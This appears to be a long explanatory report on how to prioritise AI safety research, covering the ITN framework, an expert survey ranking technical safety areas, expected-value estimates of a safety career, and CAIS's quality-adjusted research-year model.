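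*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft posted in October 2025, defends the formula against the charge that it assumes diminishing returns. It correctly argues that multiplying the three factors is an application of the chain rule, which holds for a returns curve of any shape, including one with start-up costs. But this defence helps only people who estimate the slope of that curve at the field's present size. People who base tractability on a general impression of how hard the problem is, and neglectedness on a headcount, assume logarithmic returns without noticing. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder avoid this by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which the EA Forum describes as the way existing work changes the cost-effectiveness of further work, and which can rise as a field grows.

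A low headcount can also be a bad sign. Another commenter on the tractability post had looked for groups working on adaptation to extreme heat and found none, so there was nowhere to send money. 80,000 Hours counts neglect in a problem's favour only if other people have bad reasons for ignoring it, which is harder to judge than a headcount.

### People are not interchangeable

*Against neglectedness* also argues that a few people doing unusual things solve most problems, so the fit between a person and a cause can matter far more than crowding. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied under the essay that the framework already has a score for personal fit, worth up to four points, or a factor of 100. On that scale, a researcher who is three points better suited to the large agenda should join it, because the small one leads by only 2.6 points.

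The same reply suggests measuring a field's resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, so that new money can make each additional person more useful. If returns are logarithmic, however, the value of one more researcher depends only on how many researchers there already are. Extra money makes each person more productive, but it also moves the field further along the curve of diminishing returns, and the two effects cancel exactly. A person choosing where to work should therefore count a field's researchers, and a funder should count its funding, unless the field is so short of money that new researchers can't work at all.

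### Where the problem begins and ends

The three factors are easy to confuse, and 80,000 Hours warns that informal versions of the framework lead to double counting. A neglected problem may look important because nobody has fixed it and tractable because nobody has tried the easy approaches, which would count its neglect three times. In the invented case, measuring tractability as progress per extra person would already give the small agenda its 20-fold lead, and multiplying by neglectedness would raise that to 400-fold. Judging each factor as if the others were equal avoids this. An evaluator would ask how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and how much progress each agenda would make if both were equally crowded.

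Another common mistake is to change the boundary of the problem partway through the calculation. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations with ITN, describes people who judge the importance of a broad problem but count only a narrow group of workers when they judge neglectedness. Suppose the 20 researchers in the small agenda are the ones who use its name, and 180 academics do equivalent work under another name. The field then has 200 people, and one more researcher is worth 1 microdoom instead of 10.

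An agenda's importance should also be limited to the part of the risk that the agenda could remove. The guide gives the example of technical alignment research, which its author thinks could never reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero, however much money went into it.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies much less than importance or neglectedness. Its typical problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, to reach the same chance, and the post argues that few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, which is also rare. If so, people can use a popular shortcut, which is to mostly ignore tractability and compare problems by their importance and the number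 of people working on them.

But the shortcut can inflate the scores of vaguely defined problems. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes an exploit called the "cause-stuffing pump", in which someone widens a problem to include neighbouring ones that are a thousand times as important, completely neglected and nearly impossible to solve. Importance rises a thousandfold, but under the shortcut tractability falls by at most a hundredfold, so the score goes up tenfold even though the work hasn't changed. An interpretability researcher who describes the goal as "making advanced AI go well" instead of "detecting hidden goals" does the same thing by accident. It is safer to compare agendas that are defined about equally narrowly.

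### Estimating the answer directly

Anyone who can fill in all three factors already knows the marginal value, so they may not need the factors. Directly estimating what one more person would achieve takes fewer steps and doesn't require estimating the size of the whole problem. MichaelDickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, adds that ITN evaluates problems, whereas people mostly choose between solutions. He recommends using ITN for a first look at a cause, then estimating the impact of particular interventions from their past results and adjusting for the strength of the evidence.

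The case for keeping the factors is that people can often judge each one even when they can't estimate the total. A researcher may not know how much risk another year of work on hidden goals would remove, but may have a view on how dangerous hidden goals are and a fair idea of how many people study them. Other people can then check each judgment separately. Also, a method that starts from past results doesn't help much with original research because, as 80,000 Hours points out, nobody knows how long a new discovery will take.

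In a reply under MichaelDickens's post, 80,000 Hours narrows the disagreement by recommending direct estimates for established interventions with a track record, and an assessment of the whole area for new fields. It favours assessing the whole area in new fields because organisations change what they do, and people who stay in one area build up knowledge that improves their later decisions. It adds that this applies even more to careers.

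In AI safety, ITN is useful for choosing an agenda rather than a project. The number of people working on interpretability is a poor guide to whether a three-month project is neglected, since hundreds may work in the field while nobody studies that project's question. But someone who spends ten years on an agenda will do many projects they can't list in advance, so a rough judgement of the whole area may be the best available.

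### A survey of 53 experts

The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest attempt to score technical safety research in this way. They invited 515 researchers, starting with people who had been first author on a paper about one of the topics. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them took part and gave 546 assessments, about five for each of the 105 areas.

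The meaning of the ratings depends on the wording of the two statements. The importance statement was that severe harm from AI would become significantly less likely if researchers solved the area's main problems and people put the solutions into practice. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact above $10 billion. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million" over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges".

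O'Brien and colleagues ranked these five areas highest for promise. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
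| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests for cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical work on measuring and monitoring models did well throughout, while theories of why deep learning works came last.

A separate table shows nine areas that experts rated at least 4 for importance but clearly lower for tractability. Most are security work. The widest gap, 4.75 for importance against 2.75 for tractability, is for controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces. The other security areas are securing software supply chains, protecting model weights, isolating the computers that models run on, detecting tampered models or data, and stopping models from copying themselves out. The remaining three areas are understanding how language models reason, getting models to reveal what they know, and training stronger models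 with the help of weaker ones.

O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need more money and time. A funder with $10 million to spend in two years has a good reason to look elsewhere, but a student who could work on one of them for 20 years has much less reason to, because the respondents were asked only about the first two years.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

The top of the ranking depends on ratings from very few experts. Three experts rated the importance of weapons tests, and an average of 4.67 means they gave it 5, 5 and 4. If one of the two who chose 5 had chosen 3, the area would have dropped from second place to fourteenth. The sixth-placed area, detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, has 16 ratings on each question. The same change would have lowered its rank by about two places, so its position is much more stable than those of most areas above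 it.

Agreement also doesn't measure how much an area would reduce the risk. An expert who thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth and one who thinks it would cut it by half could both strongly agree that the reduction is significant. Because of the threshold for severe harm, research that prevents accidents on the scale of a plane crash can get the same 5 as research that prevents extinction, so a reader who cares mainly about existential risk can't tell the two apart by their scores.

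For the same reason, the product compresses large differences between areas. Scores can only range from 1 to 25, so this survey could not have shown that one area was more than 25 times as promising as another, even if some are a thousand times better. The top area scored only 4.6 times as high as the bottom one. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' scales allow importance alone to vary by a factor of 100 million.

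Multiplying the ratings also treats "agree" (4) as worth exactly twice "disagree" (2), although respondents weren't told to use the scale that way. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 would have been just as reasonable, and it would put tamper-proofing, now 48th, above access control, now 44th. The choice of arithmetic matters less near the top of the ranking. Adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them leaves the same five areas at the top, because they score highly on both questions.

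A more serious problem is that different people rated different areas. Respondents picked the categories they knew, and researchers tend to work on areas they believe in. A score of 4.5 from enthusiasts in one field may mean less than a 4 from sceptics in another. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. They also say that machine-learning academics may have raised the scores of topics popular in their own field, and that the $10 million limit counts against long-term work. They ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

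The ranking leaves out 29 areas, which have no score because they received fewer than three ratings on either question. They include everything under privacy, fairness, accountability and ethics. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research are also missing. Someone who picks from the top of the list would never come across these areas, but a lack of raters isn't evidence that the work is unimportant.

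The appendix on disagreement may be more useful to a researcher than the ranking. It reports the variance of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Averaged over both questions, the variance is 0.29 for detecting hidden abilities but 2.80 for building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. Twelve experts rated the tractability of verifiable systems, and their ratings varied so much that at least one must have given a 1 and at least one a 5. The area's average score puts it 45th, a middling position that doesn't show how sharply the experts disagreed. They disagreed second most about feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, which came 60th.

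An expert who gave a 5 to an area where experts disagree may know something the others don't, or may just be attached to it. The survey didn't collect reasons, so a researcher drawn to one of these areas has to find an optimist and a sceptic and ask them for theirs. Those conversations are less useful in areas where experts agree.

### What happened to neglectedness

The promise score has no term for neglectedness, but it can still reflect crowding. The tractability statement is about a fixed sum of money, not a percentage increase, and $10 million should go further in a field that has almost no funding than in one that already has $500 million. An expert who took this into account was estimating something close to dp/dr, so multiplying that estimate by neglectedness would count crowding twice. But the statement doesn't mention current spending, and nothing in the survey shows whether respondents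 considered it. The statement also doesn't address whether someone else would provide the money anyway.

Newer rankings differ in which of the three factors they cover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the full version of Irregular's agenda, has a cost-effectiveness score that combines importance with the effort required and how much people are already working on the area. This covers all three ITN factors, but only for security. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people give their judgements over several rounds and see how others answered. It ranks risks by severity without considering how well anyone could reduce them, and it acknowledges that its priorities therefore reflect perceived danger rather than the costs and benefits of acting. A researcher could use it to judge importance but would have to estimate tractability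 and neglectedness separately.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to update their survey continuously, but its public record lists only the May 2025 version. Reasoning models had already raised new problems by the time it came out. A ranking can also go out of date because people follow it. If 80 researchers read that an agenda with 20 people was the most promising and all of them joined, then under logarithmic returns the next person to join would add only a fifth as much as the first of the 80 did.

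## How is the expected value of one researcher's safety work calculated?

ITN scores compare one problem with another. Someone deciding whether to become a safety researcher may want an answer in lives or dollars, which they can set against other ways of doing good, such as giving to charity. The standard calculation multiplies three quantities:

lives saved = fall in risk from the person's work × counterfactual share × people at stake

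The counterfactual share is the part of the work that nobody else would have done. The fall in risk is the hardest to estimate. It depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much research the field does in total, and how much difference a little more would make.

### What one more unit of effort does

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk, so analysts often assume that each doubling of the field's total effort removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining risk. If the risk is 10 per cent and k is 5 per cent, one doubling lowers the risk to 9.5 per cent and a second to about 9.03 per cent.

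Suppose a total effort of N₀ leaves a risk of R₀. Raising the effort to N takes log₂(N/N₀) doublings, and each one multiplies the risk by 1 − k:

R = R₀ × (1 − k)^log₂(N/N₀)

The slope of this curve is the change in risk from one more unit of effort:

dR/dN = R × ln(1 − k) ÷ (N × ln 2)

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the risk falls. When k is 5 per cent, ln(0.95) ÷ ln 2 is about −0.074, so one more unit lowers the risk by about 0.074 × R/N. Spreading the 5 per cent evenly over a doubling would give 0.05 × R/N per unit, but returns diminish, so the first unit of a doubling lowers the risk more than the last.

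The three ITN factors in this formula are importance (R), tractability (0.074) and neglectedness (1/N). If the risk (R) is 10 per cent and the field's total effort (N) is 10,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year averts 0.1 × 0.074 ÷ 10,000, or 0.74 microdooms.

### Average and marginal effect

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) traces the idea of a fixed percentage per doubling to comments on a table that Jordan Taylor posted on the EA Forum in 2022. Taylor used the table to estimate the value of a safety career under several sets of opinions. Taylor assumed that the field had a 10 per cent chance of preventing disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers.

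Dividing the field's total effect by the number of researchers gives the average effect per researcher, but a person deciding whether to join needs the marginal effect, which is what one more researcher would add. A commenter pointed out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If so, the second 500 add less than the first 500, and the thousandth researcher adds less than the average.

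The average effect per researcher can be much larger than the effect of adding one more. One model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that risk falls with the logarithm of the workforce, and that 100,000 people would cut it by 20 percentage points. Under these assumptions, 350 people cut it by about 10 points, an average of about 290 microdooms each, but the next person to join averts only 49. With 1,100 people in the field, the next one would avert about 16. Another model in the same post divides a 10-point reduction unequally among 350 people. This gives a mean of 286 microdooms per person, which again doesn't measure how much a newcomer would add.

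Taylor accepted the objection and added a correction factor, which assumes that each researcher contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before. The user sets that percentage by estimating how much less the field would achieve at half its size. If a user thinks half the field would achieve 80 per cent as much, the next researcher's estimated contribution is about 18 per cent of the average. A logarithmic curve fitted to the same answer gives 29 per cent, so making the correction matters more here than the choice of curve.

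The commenter suggested that doubling the number of researchers might remove 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Anyone who uses such a figure should check that it fits their view of what the whole field achieves. If 1,000 researchers together prevent only 10 per cent of disasters, and the doubling from 500 to 1,000 accounts for all 10 per cent, then the first 500 achieve nothing. Someone who finds that absurd has to assume either that the whole field prevents more or that each doubling removes less.

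### A student's estimate

Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, deciding between safety research and starting a business and donating the profits. The post uses inputs meant to be sceptical, so that its estimate would be a lower bound. It expresses the estimate as an equivalent donation to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives, mostly in poor countries.

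| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A forecast that Hazem later withdrew |
| Risk removed per doubling of effort | 5% | A forum comment |
| The student's effort | 1.7 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work, adjusted for inexperience |
| The field's total effort | about 15,000 researcher-years | No derivation given |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | Hazem's judgement |
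| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and two guesses |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

The 3.6 years run from graduation in May 2029 to the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. Hazem assumes a safety career ends then, either because AI solves the remaining problems or because everyone dies. A study of Norwegian universities found that the less productive half of researchers produce 15 per cent of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem applies that rate to the first two years and 0.7 times the average to the rest, which gives the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's output.

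Most of the people at stake haven't been born. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 per cent chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. That gives 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02 = 165 billion expected future births. Halving this to account for the chance that people would eventually recover from an AI catastrophe, then adding the 8 billion people alive today, gives about 90 billion people at stake.

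The marginal formula then gives

fall in risk: 0.0075 × 0.074 × 1.7 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 0.063 microdooms

after the counterfactual share: 0.063 × 0.3 ≈ 0.019 microdooms

lives saved: 0.019 ÷ 1,000,000 × 90 billion ≈ 1,700

equivalent donation: 1,700 × $4,000 ≈ $6.8 million.

That is 19 nanodooms for a whole career, whereas the microdooms post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. Most of the gap comes from Hazem assuming a much lower risk and a much larger field.

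### Twice as much as the inputs imply

Hazem's calculator gives $13.6 million, which at $4,000 per life means 3,400 lives instead of 1,700. The post doesn't show the intermediate steps, but it contains some clues about them.

Hazem mentions a reduction of 7 per cent per doubling in a reply to a comment, and another result in the post fits that figure better than 5 per cent. In the post, the career is worth about $2.5 million a year if the risk is lowered to 0.38 per cent, and $1 million if the reduction per doubling is also lowered to 3 per cent. For that second case, the formula gives about $1.1 million if the reduction was originally 7 per cent and $1.5 million if it was 5 per cent.

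Using 7 per cent raises the total only to $9.6 million. Adjusting the cost of saving a life could account for the rest. Hazem reasons that a child saved by a donation today might have been saved anyway by AGI, or might die soon afterwards in an AI catastrophe, so a donation is worth about 74 per cent of its face value. That raises the cost per life to about $5,400, and the total to $13.0 million. But the post also applies this discount later, when it converts $13.6 million into a mid-career donation of $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year. If the calculator had already adjusted the cost per life, the discount would be counted twice.

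The calculator may instead leave out the halving for recovery, which would give $13.1 million with 173 billion people at stake and 5 per cent per doubling. Both explanations give figures within 5 per cent of the published result, and nothing in the post rules either out, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Someone who accepts the stated inputs should use $6.8 million.

### The wrong forecast

In May 2026, readers found an error much larger than a factor of two. Hazem had attributed the 0.75 per cent risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records. One of its members replied that the group's published figure was 25 per cent, 33 times as high. Hazem could not say where 0.75 per cent had come from, and had probably failed to check it while using the AI model Claude to find sources. The post had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of AGI that didn't exist, as the real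 one was from January 2023.

Hazem left the calculation unchanged but warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses it only to show what sceptical assumptions imply. The member who found the errors thought it still worked as a conservative estimate.

The result is proportional to the risk, so putting 25 per cent into the formula raises $6.8 million to about $226 million. That substitution isn't quite valid, because Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. People could survive a takeover, whereas Hazem's 90 billion assumes that they all die. The 11 forecasters' estimates also ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent. The combined estimate was 14 per cent for the five who, before joining the group, hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously.

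The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In this survey, a catastrophe means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years, so an analyst who multiplied either figure by the number of people alive and all their descendants would overstate the expected loss.

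More discussion may not settle the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

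### How low is the floor?

Hazem's case works without agreement on the size of the risk, as long as the expected value stays high when the estimates put into it are low. Hazem argues that someone would have to hold several sceptical beliefs at once to reject a safety career. The marginal formula shows how much each belief matters.

| Change to Hazem's inputs | Value of the career |
|---|---|
| None | $6.8 million |
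| Risk of 0.38% instead of 0.75% | $3.4 million |
| 3% per doubling instead of 5% | $4.0 million |
| Only people alive today count | $0.6 million |
| All three changes | $0.18 million |
| Risk of 25% | $226 million |

The 0.38 per cent is an estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It comes from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people who had forecast earlier questions very accurately. Hazem proposes 3 per cent per doubling as a very sceptical value.

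Of the three changes, leaving out future people makes the biggest difference, and whether to do so is a moral question that no forecast could settle. Hazem's method counts each future person who never exists because of extinction as a loss equal to a child's death from malaria, which many people would reject. With all three changes, the career is worth about $50,000 for each year of work, or $68,000 after the discount on donations. A successful entrepreneur or a well-paid engineer could donate that much, so the floor is lower than the post suggests.

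Some of the other inputs are also guesses. For the reduction per doubling, Hazem writes, "I'll have to make it up." The post calls the 30 per cent counterfactual share "a judgment call" and says the 2 per cent risk per generation from other causes has no empirical basis.

Hazem's evidence on replacement may support a lower share. Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that new researchers aren't fully replaceable, but if applicants are increasing faster than places, each place is more likely to have a good runner-up. A student who expects to create a new post or bring a rare skill has a better argument for 30 per cent than one who would take an existing post.

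The inputs also depend on one another. A student who adopts the superforecasters' low estimate of risk should probably also adopt their later date for AGI, which Hazem puts at around 2040. That would allow a career of more than ten years and about four times as much adjusted effort, but the field's total effort would also grow, cancelling some or all of the gain. The post changes only the risk, so it combines the superforecasters' risk estimate with another group's date for AGI.

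### One life a year or 25,000

An estimate posted on LessWrong in April 2026 shows how quickly moderate-looking changes multiply. It is measured in years of life and includes a deliberately low case and a median case.

In the low case, 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left and extinction comes in 30 years, so only the last ten years of each life are at stake. A field of 10,000 researchers works for 20 years and has a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. In the median case, extinction comes in ten years and people would otherwise have lived longer. A field of 2,500 researchers works for five years and has a 50 per cent chance of cutting the risk by five percentage points.

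| | Low case | Median case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Expected cut in risk | 0.01 points | 2.5 points | 250 |
| Researchers sharing the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Years of work by each | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Years of life saved per year of work | about 40 | 1 million | about 25,000 |

The four ratios multiply to 24,000, and rounding accounts for the rest. If an average person has 40 years left, a year of research saves one life in the low case. In the median case it saves 25,000, or one every five minutes of working time. Most of the gap comes from the expected cut in risk, the input with the least evidence. Both cases divide the field's total effect by its headcount, as Taylor's table did at first, so they estimate the average effect per researcher.

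The low and median cases lead to different decisions. According to a claim cited in the estimate, giving £3,000 a year to effective charities saves 1.2 lives, slightly more than a year of research is expected to save in the low case. In the median case, a donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to match the researcher.

Someone unsure which case is right should weight them by probability. If the median case has a 1 per cent chance of being right and the low case 99 per cent, the expected result is 0.01 × 25,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 251 lives a year. Research still has a much higher expected value than the alternative, but nearly all of that value comes from a case this person thinks is almost certainly wrong. A reader who won't rely on such a small chance has little reason to find the result persuasive.

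### Entering the field and choosing within it

These models can support entering the field over donating to global health charities. The case is strongest for someone who counts benefits to future generations, thinks the risk is at least a few per cent, and expects to add work that others wouldn't do. For that person, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision. The models assume that safety work does good on balance, which several of Hazem's commenters disputed.

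Donations to global health are a weak benchmark for safety work if the reader already accepts the argument about AI. MichaelDickens, commenting on Hazem's post, suggested comparing safety work with other ways of improving the long-term future. Hazem had chosen GiveWell as the benchmark to persuade people who care about global poverty but doubt that AI is dangerous.

The comparison changes if the entrepreneur would donate to AI safety instead. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to employ a researcher as good as the student, and that either one would add the same amount of work that nobody else would have done. The student then has to give only $200,000 a year, rather than $5.1 million, to match a career in research, because the probability of catastrophe, the number of people at stake and the reduction per doubling are the same on both sides and cancel.

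The same cancellation makes the models useless for choosing a research agenda. If a student is comparing interpretability with scalable oversight, the risk of catastrophe and the number of people at stake are the same for both. The 5 per cent per doubling is an average over the whole field, and the 15,000 researcher-years combine every kind of safety work. Hazem's calculator would therefore give both agendas the same value, even if a year on one did ten times as much good as a year on the other. To compare them, the student would need separate figures for each agenda, or relevance weights that compare an hour on one with an hour on the other.

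The unequal model in the microdooms post assumes that a tenth of the people in the field account for nine-tenths of the impact. Someone at the 90th percentile then averts 269 microdooms and someone at the 10th averts 14, a 19-fold difference. Working on the right problem could account for much of that difference, but the model doesn't separate its effect from that of ability, so a student can't use it to decide which problem to work on.

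## Can expected-value models rank one research agenda above another?

Expected-value models can rank one research agenda above another, but only after someone has decided how much an hour of work on each agenda is worth. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned a detailed expected-value model to compare ways of getting more people to do safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the model to a prize, a social event and a workshop for machine-learning researchers. CAIS also applied it to programmes for students.

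### Quality-adjusted research years

CAIS measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of microdooms. One QARY is a year of full-time research (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability, working now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. CAIS preferred this unit because it is possible to find evidence about how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on. Estimating how much that research reduces existential risk requires much stronger assumptions.

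The expected QARYs from one participant are

s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt

where t is the number of years since the programme began.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Value of an hour from this type of researcher: scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| a | Ability, relative to the average machine-learning researcher |
| h(t) | Share of a full-time year spent on research |
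| r(t) | Relevance weight of the research agenda |
| p(t) | Productivity, relative to the person's peak |
| d(t) | Discount for work done later |
| q(t) | Probability that the person still works in AI |

The integral adds up these contributions over 60 years. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

An agenda's relevance weight is the number of hours of work on adversarial robustness that one hour of work on that agenda is worth, so adversarial robustness itself has a weight of 1. CAIS gives a weight of 10 to trojan detection, which looks for harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, and 100 to power aversion, which tries to stop AI systems from seeking power. Topics with little relevance to safety get 0.

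In CAIS's simplest example, a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 scientists of average ability who would otherwise do no work relevant to safety. It gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of spending the next 60 years on adversarial robustness. Nobody leaves the field or becomes less productive, and later work counts as much as earlier work.

per person: 60 years × 0.01 × 1 = 0.6 QARYs

whole programme: 100 × 0.6 = 60 QARYs

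per $1 million: 60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 QARYs

The programme can expect to win over one person, who then contributes 60 years of work.

### The weights decide the ranking

The same programme would produce 600 QARYs if it steered people towards trojan detection and 6,000 if it steered them towards power aversion. The rest of the calculation is identical, so the results differ in the same proportion as the weights, which CAIS staff chose using their own judgement. The model shows how they rank the three agendas and what that ranking implies for spending, but it is not evidence that the ranking is right.

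CAIS estimated that the Trojan Detection Challenge, a real contest that cost $65,000, produced 26 QARYs, and that a hypothetical $50,000 prize for power aversion would produce 490, about 19 times as many. CAIS gave power aversion only ten times the weight of trojans, and the rest of the gap probably comes from what the contestants were already working on. CAIS assumed that half the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered the real contest already worked on trojans, with a weight of 10, and the other half on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. Moving 2 per cent of their research to trojans raises that average by about 0.1, whereas moving 2 per cent to power aversion, with a weight of 100, would raise it by about 1.9.

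CAIS acknowledges that relevance is unsettled and that choosing between two plausible views of it could change a programme's estimated impact more than a thousandfold. A weight is also valid only for an agenda of a certain size. If returns are logarithmic, the weight of an agenda that grew tenfold should fall to a tenth of its old value. Anyone using CAIS's 2023 weights today would need to check how many people have joined each agenda since then.

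### Research now or research later

CAIS counts research done a year from now as worth 20 per cent less than research done today, on the grounds that new fields often grow exponentially, so an early researcher joins a field of three people rather than 300. This argument about neglectedness applies much more strongly to a tiny agenda than to a crowded one, but the model uses the same discount rate for every agenda.

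The results at this rate include two baselines, in which a funder pays someone of ten times average ability to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
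| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The professional programmes rank in the same order at every discount rate because they all affect research that starts immediately, but the order of the student programmes changes with the rate. The student group includes PhD students, who will produce research soon, so it ranks first among the student programmes when the rate is very high and joint last when it is very low. At very low rates, the undergraduate stipends rank above everything else CAIS compared.

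Some researchers think later work will be more valuable because they will have better models to study and clearer concepts to use. If research gains 20 per cent in value each year, a year of research today is worth 0.23 years of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. At CAIS's rate, it is worth six years of that later research. The two estimates of the value of a student's future work relative to a professional's current work therefore differ about 26-fold.

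The discount depends on when the work is done, not when its results become useful. Work that a theorist does today on a ten-year problem is therefore not discounted for its slow payoff, but if a student needs five years of training first, their first year of research loses two-thirds of its value.

### Questions about the numbers

Commenters on the EA Forum examined the estimate for the NeurIPS social, by far the most cost-effective programme. One read the code and found that, in the model, the event raised the average relevance of attendees' research by 25 per cent, from 0.206 to 0.257. The commenter also suspected an error, because the code seemed to divide by 400 attendees when the model produced about 312 on average. Half a QARY per attendee seemed a lot for one social event, especially as CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. But some attendees were professors, whose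 work counts ten times as much as a scientist's, so a small change in what they study could produce a large total.

Another commenter asked how CAIS had estimated the number of people who changed topic. CAIS replied that it had asked people with experience of these programmes what participants worked on before and after, then multiplied their answers by its own relevance weights. It said it would prefer to survey participants directly in future. The commenter still didn't know the reasons behind the answers CAIS had collected, and thought the model might help CAIS turn its intuitions into decisions but was much less useful to anyone else.

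In its defence, CAIS said that the ranking of its programmes hardly depends on these guesses, because the assumed effect on people's topics differs only about twofold between programmes, while the cost per participant differs about 20-fold. The commenter pointed out that a much larger difference in effect would change the ranking, and that nobody had measured the difference. Even if CAIS is right, its defence doesn't extend to ranking agendas. The relevance weight cancels when someone compares two events that promote the same agenda, but a researcher choosing between agendas is trying to find out how their weights differ.

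### Alignment in general or alignment with animals

MichaelDickens's *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (24 March 2026) compares two lines of work. General alignment is the problem of getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any chosen goal without killing everyone. Alignment-to-animals means making sure such an AI also cares about animal welfare. He built the model in Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain quantities. The user enters a range, and the program draws random values from it.

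| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| How many times cheaper alignment-to-animals is to solve | 3 to 30 |
| Field-building multiplier for alignment-to-animals | 1 to 10 |
| Probability that researchers solve general alignment | 12% |
| Probability that an aligned AI is bad for animals by default | 30% |
| Harm of the bad outcome, relative to the benefit of the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The multiplier reflects the hope that early spending on a new field attracts more money and people. General alignment gets none because it is already well known. The 12 per cent comes from a second model, which compares expected spending on alignment with a cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion.

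Work on alignment-to-animals pays off only if researchers also solve general alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise have been bad for animals. Squiggle's standard treatment of the first two ranges gives averages of about 12 and 4, so the expected progress per dollar, relative to general alignment, is

12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3 ≈ 1.7.

MichaelDickens reports the same 1.7, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.22 to 5.1. At the low end, general alignment is more than four times as cost-effective. Progress on the two problems may also differ in value, so this figure isn't enough to decide where to spend money.

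His second result measures how much each dollar helps animals. General alignment helps them too, since the model gives an aligned AI a 70 per cent chance of being good for them. He estimates that alignment-to-animals helps animals 2.7 times as much per dollar as general alignment, with an interval from 0.34 to 7.9. Counting the benefit to humans as well would raise the value of general alignment relative to this estimate.

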